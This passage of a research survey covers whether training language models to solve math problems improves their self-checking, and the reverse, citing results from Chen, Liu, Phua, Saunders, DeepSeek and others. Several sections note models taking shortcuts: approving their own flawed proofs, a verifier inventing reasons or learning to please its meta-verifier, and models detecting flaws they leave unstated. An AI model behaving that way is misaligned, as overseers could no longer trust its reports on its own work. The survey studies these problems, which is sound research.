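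Wang and colleagues call the uncertain stage implicit self-verification. The model had to compare two parts of the text to be uncertain in the right places, and nobody had labelled any step as wrong. But it did not make full use of the comparison, because it spread its probability over all 97 numbers. With equal error rates, an ideal predictor would split its probability between the two possible answers. The experiment shows that training on prediction alone can teach a small model to detect a contradiction, and that more training can make it stop relying on its written steps.

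In *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?*, Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) studied a different weakness. They trained transformers with about 6 million parameters on records of a program solving SAT puzzles with 50 variables. At each step, the model had to decide whether to continue or go back and try something else. A conventional program worked out the consequences of each choice and exposed any contradiction, so the model only had to recognise a dead end that was already visible.

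The right decision depends only on the puzzle's current state, but the ordinary transformer also learned to use the search history. Phua and colleagues compared 28,420 pairs of cases with the same current state but different earlier steps. The model preferred the same action in only 71% of the pairs. When they removed the history, leaving only the puzzle and its current state, the model solved 4.8% of the puzzles.

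They then trained the same kind of model on the same records but blocked it from looking at earlier steps. Its choices no longer depended on the history, and it solved 93.4% of the puzzles when given only the current state. An ordinary transformer trained on 100,000 separate states instead of complete records solved 93.0%. Transformers can therefore learn the rule, but when trained on full records of the search, they can instead learn shortcuts that fail outside training.

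A language model that checks its own reasoning also has the full record of its search in its context. It could learn to write "wait" after a certain number of steps, or to accept an answer because the solution is long enough, without examining the answer. Phua and colleagues suggest clearing the earlier steps from the model's context before each decision. They did not test this on language models or try reinforcement learning, which might penalise such shortcuts when they lead to wrong answers.

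## Does training one ability improve the other?

One way to test whether self-checking is a by-product of learning to solve problems is to train a model only to solve problems and see whether it gets better at checking. Researchers can then start again from the original model, train it only to check, and see whether it gets better at solving. This is a more direct test than comparing different models, which can't settle the question because models that differ in problem-solving usually differ in many other ways.

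In February 2026, Chen and colleagues trained models to solve problems and, in separate runs, to check solutions in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*. They gave the post-trained versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters 1,000 steps each of reinforcement learning on the same mathematics data. In the solving run, a model earned a reward for a correct final answer. In the checking run, it judged its own solutions and earned a reward for a correct verdict. Half of these solutions were right and half were wrong, because otherwise a model that solves a fifth of its problems could earn the reward 80% of the time by calling every solution wrong.

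The table gives percentages. The solving scores are averages over six mathematics tests.

| Parameters | Checking, before | Checking, after solving run | Checking, after checking run | Solving, after solving run | Solving, after checking run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 | 20.2 | 21.7 |
| 3 billion | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 | 28.5 | 29.5 |
| 7 billion | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 | 38.9 | 38.4 |

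Chen and colleagues conclude that getting better at solving does not make a model correspondingly better at checking, but this holds only for the two smaller of their three models. In the largest, training on solving raised checking accuracy by 4.3 points, almost as much as the 5.0 points from training on checking directly. The same training made the 3-billion-parameter model worse at checking. A result from one model isn't enough to establish whether transfer grows with size.

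The smallest model's large gain from the checking run is also hard to interpret. The model started at 45.6%, below the 50% expected from random guessing on yes-no verdicts. Part of the gain may come from losing a bias towards one verdict, or from stating verdicts more clearly, rather than from spotting more mistakes.

In the other direction, models trained only to check solved about as many problems as models trained to solve. The differences in the last two columns are too small to rank the two methods. Half of each average comes from three competition tests (AMC 2023, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025) with only 100 problems in total. If a model goes from never solving one AIME problem to always solving it, its average rises by more than half a point.

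The models trained to check also wrote shorter solutions. Chen and colleagues suggest that these models check when they detect a likely error and skip unnecessary checks. To test this, they had GPT-4.1 insert mistakes into partial solutions to 1,545 problems and asked the models to finish them. The model trained to check reached the right answer much more often than the original model, while the model trained to solve did so only slightly more often. This supports their explanation, although only for inserted mistakes.

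### How well could the models solve problems before?

If the solving run barely improved a model's problem-solving, the checking run could match it with little improvement. Interpreting the match therefore requires the original models' scores, and two other groups tested those models. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives scores on MATH, a large set of competition problems. *Trust, But Verify* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) gives scores on MATH500, a sample of 500 of those problems that Chen's team also used.

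| Parameters | Original model, Qwen report | Original model, Liu and colleagues | After Chen's solving run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 55.2% | 37.5% | 53.7% |
| 3 billion | 65.9% | 61.0% | 59.6% |
| 7 billion | 75.5% | 73.8% | 70.9% |

On this test, the two larger models scored lower after 1,000 steps of training than other researchers found for the same models without it. The groups used different prompts and sampling settings, which matter, since the two scores for the original 1.5-billion-parameter model differ by almost 18 points. The training seems to have helped on other tests. *Optimization-like Reasoning in LLMs over Expanding Search Spaces* (2026) reports that the original 3-billion-parameter model solved 36.8% of the AMC problems with a limit of 2,048 tokens per response. After Chen's solving run, it solved 50.9%.

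A comparison within Chen's own study avoids these differences. For the smallest model, the researchers generated many answers to each problem on four tests and scored only the most common one. The original model averaged 23.1%, the model trained to solve 23.4%, and the model trained to check 25.1%. Training to solve had almost no effect on this score, but this kind of vote can hide some of the benefit of training. A model that gives its most common answer more consistently can do better on single attempts without doing better in a vote.

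Improvement may have been small because the models had practised solving problems before Chen's experiment began. According to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report*, their post-training included preference tuning on mathematics, which used answers that passed a quality check as good examples and answers that failed as bad ones. The models had probably had much less practice at checking, which may partly explain why the two runs had different effects. A fairer test would start from base models, which have not had this post-training.

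### Starting from base models

Liu and colleagues did this with the base versions of the same three models. They rewarded one copy of each model only for correct answers, and another for both correct answers and correct verdicts on its own solutions. The training set was 8,523 of the harder MATH problems. The table gives average percentages over five tests.

| Parameters | Training | Problems solved | Correct verdicts on own solutions |
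|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | None | 1.1 | 20.2 |
| 1.5 billion | Answers only | 24.0 | 26.8 |
| 1.5 billion | Answers and verdicts | 24.4 | 74.5 |
| 3 billion | None | 14.1 | 25.3 |
| 3 billion | Answers only | 32.5 | 35.8 |
| 3 billion | Answers and verdicts | 33.5 | 74.3 |
| 7 billion | None | 17.5 | 50.5 |
| 7 billion | Answers only | 41.7 | 46.6 |
| 7 billion | Answers and verdicts | 42.9 | 69.2 |

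Training on answers alone greatly improved problem-solving in models of every size. Checking improved a little in the two smaller models and got worse in the largest. Even the small improvements may come from following the answer format more often rather than from better judgement, because a verdict counted only if the model put exactly the right score in a box, and base models often ignore such instructions.

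After training on answers alone, models of all three sizes judged their own solutions correctly about as often as they solved the problems. The two rates were within ten percentage points of each other on all five tests. On MATH500, for instance, the largest model solved 74.5% of the problems and judged 75.9% of its solutions correctly. A model that called all its solutions correct would produce this pattern, so these models were probably approving nearly everything they wrote.

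That is strong evidence against the idea that rewarding correct answers automatically teaches a model to judge its solutions when asked. The same training could still improve the checks a model makes while it is working on a problem.

Adding verdicts to the training raised the scores sharply, but some of this rise is also not evidence of skill at checking. The smallest model solved 24.4% of the problems, so it could have got about 76% of its verdicts right by rejecting every answer, slightly more than the 74.5% it achieved. On AIME 2024, all three models would have scored higher by rejecting every answer. MATH500 gives clearer evidence of skill. The smallest model solved 54.6% of those problems, so giving the same verdict every time would have scored at most about 55%, and the model scored 75.9%. The two larger models also beat the best constant verdict on MATH500, by 17 and 9 points.

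In Liu's study, problem-solving improved by only 0.4 to 1.2 points when the training included verdicts. This supports transfer from checking to solving much less strongly than Chen's result seems to. But Liu's study used only one checking prompt for every eight problems, and all its models also trained on solving, so the checking practice had less to add.

### Why practice at checking might help with solving

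One explanation for Chen's result is that models often check an answer by solving the problem again. *S²R* (2025), a paper on training models to check and correct themselves, reports that existing models tend to do this when asked to verify an answer. Training a model to check would then also give it practice at solving. For example, if a model is asked whether a sum equals 24, works out that it equals 26 and correctly rejects the claim, the reward reinforces all the reasoning that led to 26.

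Rewarding the model's verdict on an answer gives less precise feedback than rewarding the answer itself. If the true sum is 25, the model earns the full reward for rejecting 24 even though its own result was also wrong. The checking run still did about as well as the solving run, which would make sense if both mostly brought out abilities the models already had.

If a model checks answers by re-solving the problem, training on either skill should improve the other, since a better solver would also be a better checker. That fits the 7-billion-parameter model, but not the 3-billion-parameter model, whose checking got worse as it trained on solving. To separate the two skills, researchers could train a model only on checks that don't re-solve the problem. *S²R* collected such checks by telling a model to verify an answer "without re-solving the problem" and filtering out invalid results. If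 training on these alone also improved problem-solving, re-solving could not be the explanation.

Learning to use criticism can also improve first attempts. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a model that had stopped improving under ordinary RLVR and was then trained to revise its solutions in response to comments from a separately trained verifier. Its success rate before receiving any comments rose from 10.7% to 14.7% on one set of difficult problems and from 36.7% to 47.7% on another.

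When the model wrote the comments itself, the average gain was still 6.1 points, so most of the benefit did not depend on a better checker. But unlike Chen's experiment, this one doesn't isolate checking, because the model was also practising writing correct solutions.

### Earlier verifiers and critics

Researchers trained models to check answers well before they studied how this affects problem-solving. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI trained one model to write solutions and another, the verifier, to estimate whether a solution was correct. The first model wrote many solutions to each problem, and the system returned the one the verifier rated highest. According to OpenAI, a 6-billion-parameter model with a verifier slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to solve the problems.

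The verifiers needed plenty of data. OpenAI believes that verifiers trained on too few problems memorised the final answers instead of learning anything more general about mathematical reasoning. Any trained checker runs this risk, because one that knows the answer can give correct verdicts without examining the solution. The solver and the verifier were trained separately, so the experiment showed the value of a good checker but not whether training either skill improves the other.

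In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI fine-tuned single models to summarise some aspect of a text, to judge whether a summary had a flaw, and to describe the flaw. One critique corrected a summary that placed a story in a medieval kingdom when it was set in a video game. People given the models' critiques found about 50% more flaws in summaries.

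The researchers then tested whether the models could describe the flaws they detected. They chose between two answers to the same question in two ways. The first method kept the answer the model considered less likely to contain a flaw. In the second, the model wrote a critique of each answer, people judged how serious each described flaw was, and the researchers kept the answer with the less serious flaw. If the first method picks better answers, the model's judgement of whether an answer is flawed contains information that its critiques leave out.

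The first method was better for summaries, and its advantage did not shrink in more capable models. It was also better for SAT puzzles, but worse for addition and for a reading test. Saunders and colleagues conclude that models sometimes detect flaws that they don't state. They also offer a less interesting explanation for the summary result. A model could recognise the style of a writer whose summaries often had flaws, and lower its rating without finding a flaw in the summary it was rating.

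Transfer can therefore fail even between two forms of checking. These models were trained both to judge and to explain, yet their explanations did not always become as good as their judgements.

Two years later, *Generative Verifiers* (2024) reported that producing and checking can help each other. The researchers had a model learn both from examples, using ordinary next-token prediction. They minimised

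$$L = L_{\text{checking}} + \lambda L_{\text{solving}}$$

where λ controls how much weight the solving examples receive. The checking examples ended in a verdict, sometimes after written reasoning, and the solving examples were correct solutions. Since both were just text to predict, one model could learn them together without any change to its design.

### Training both at once

By 2025, several groups had applied this idea in reinforcement learning. In *Incentivizing LLMs to Self-Verify Their Answers*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that after they had trained a model to solve mathematics problems, using a general-purpose verifier to choose among its answers brought only small gains. They attributed this to a mismatch between the verifier and the solutions the trained model writes. So they trained the model to check its own answers during the same process, so that its checking would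 change along with its solving.

An experiment by Liu and colleagues supports this reasoning. In their main method, a model practised checking solutions it had just written. In another version, it practised checking solutions from a model that had already finished training on answers alone. The two versions solved problems about equally well, but the second was much worse at checking its own solutions. A model seems to need practice on its own current mistakes, which would be surprising if checking were a single general skill.

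Joint training also changed how models checked their work while solving. When asked for the smallest positive multiple of 30 that uses only the digits 0 and 2, the 7-billion-parameter model trained on answers alone gave 222. It then tried to verify this by showing that 222 is divisible by 2 and 3, which proves only that it is a multiple of 6. The jointly trained model answered 2220 and also checked that it was divisible by 10. Joint training raised accuracy by 6.5 points among the 7-billion-parameter models' solutions that contained words such as "verify" or "recheck".

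How researchers combine the two kinds of training may also matter. Chen and colleagues compared several schedules, and the table also includes results from training on one skill alone. All scores are for problem-solving.

| Training | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving only | 20.2% | 28.5% | 38.9% |
| Checking only | 21.7% | 29.5% | 38.4% |
| Both in every step | 21.1% | 28.5% | 37.2% |
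| Checking first, then solving | 21.6% | 29.1% | 38.7% |
| Alternating phases | 22.7% | 29.4% | 40.3% |

Alternating did best for two of the three models, but it beat training on solving alone by only 0.9 to 2.5 points. For the 3-billion-parameter model, it did no better than training on checking alone. Because these averages come from so few competition problems, the consistent advantage over training on solving alone is more convincing than the order of the other methods.

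*FABSVer* (2026) uses a different design, in which the model writes its reasoning, its answer and a verdict on that answer in a single response. It gets the highest reward only if the answer and the verdict are both correct. A correct verdict on a wrong answer still gets a reward of 0.25, so training encourages the model to recognize its wrong answers but favors correct answers more strongly.

### A trained checker for proofs

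Most of this work used problems with a short final answer that a program can compare with an answer key, but proofs can't be checked this way. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), Shao, Luo and colleagues at DeepSeek report that models rewarded for final answers often call incorrect proofs valid, even ones with obvious errors. They conclude that rewarding final answers does not naturally teach a model to check proofs.

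They therefore trained a verifier. They collected 17,503 problems from mathematics contests, had a model write proofs, and asked experts to score a sample of them. A complete proof scored 1, a sound proof with small errors or gaps scored 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed proof scored 0. The verifier had to list any problems it found and then predict the score, and it received a higher reward the closer its prediction was to the experts' score.

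A verifier could still earn that reward if it correctly gave a bad proof a score of 0 but invented the reasons. To prevent this, the researchers trained a separate model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the problems the verifier listed were real and justified the score. Adding the meta-verifier's ratings to the verifier's reward raised the average quality of the verifier's analyses from 0.85 to 0.96 without changing how accurately it predicted scores. However, the meta-verifier also measured this improvement, so the verifier may partly have learned to write analyses that the meta-verifier rates highly.

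Next, they used the verifier to train a model to write proofs. This model could improve a proof when the verifier pointed out errors. But when it had to write and assess a proof in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even if the verifier easily found flaws.

Shao and colleagues then rewarded honest self-assessment directly. If s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the score the model gives itself, and m is the quality of its written analysis, then the reward for a properly formatted response is

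$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1 - |s' - s|)\,m$$

A worthless proof scores 0 if the model labels it complete, and up to 0.24 if the model labels it worthless and explains why. A complete proof that the model correctly labels complete scores up to 1, so a correctly reported failure always scores lower than a success.

After this training, the model's self-assessments became useful for picking out its better proofs. The researchers had the model make 32 separate attempts at each problem in an Olympiad-level set, revising each proof until it gave itself full marks or reached a limit. The proofs it rated best scored well above the average attempt. However, DeepSeek's own verifier assigned these scores, and the model had learned to agree with that verifier, so the results can't show how often both miss the same error.

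Human experts, who provided a more independent test, judged that the system had fully solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition on which the best human score was 90. To get these results, the system began with 64 proofs for each problem and wrote 64 analyses checking each proof, or 4,096 analyses before the first revision. It then revised the most promising proofs for up to 16 rounds, stopping early if one passed all 64 checks.

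DeepSeek also trained its model on checking proofs before writing them, since each round of proof-writer training started from the latest verifier. This resembles one of Chen's schedules at a much larger scale. But DeepSeek didn't compare this proof-writer with one that had no checking practice, so the study can't show how much the practice contributed to the proofs.

### What a checked answer reveals about the model

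An AI system can check mathematics or code with the model's own judgement, a trained verifier, or a conventional program. For proofs, the program may be a formal checker such as Lean, which accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. For code, it is usually a set of tests, which can catch errors only on the inputs they cover.

When a conventional program checks a model's answers, success shows that the model can produce right answers, but almost nothing about whether it can recognise them. If a model writes a valid proof in 1% of its attempts, then in 500 independent attempts it has a 99% chance of writing at least one, which a formal checker can pick out. On AdvancedMathBench, GPT-5.5 accepted 78.9% of valid proofs and 26.7% of invalid ones. If a judge with those error rates replaced the formal checker, only about 3% of the proofs it accepted would be valid. The rates come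 from proofs chosen because they were hard to judge, but even a much better judge would accept many invalid proofs when valid ones are so rare.

Tests written by a person provide outside information about what the program should do. But if the model writes its own tests, it can build the same misunderstanding into both the program and the tests, so a pass depends partly on the model's own judgement.

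Success with a trained verifier shows that a model can learn to check answers, but not that it had the ability before the training. Liu's models improved faster at checking than at solving, which hints that training may have brought out an ability they already had. But a model can also raise its checking score quickly by learning to reject more answers on hard problems.

The only direct way to measure self-verification is to compare a model's verdicts on its own outputs with an answer key or expert judgement that it can't see. To conclude that the ability is a by-product of other training, researchers must also know that nobody trained the model to check. That was largely true of the base models Kadavath and colleagues tested in 2022, but researchers can't safely assume it of a model released in 2026. Methods for training self-checking have been published since at least 2025, and if a model's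 training is secret, its good self-checking could come from any of them.
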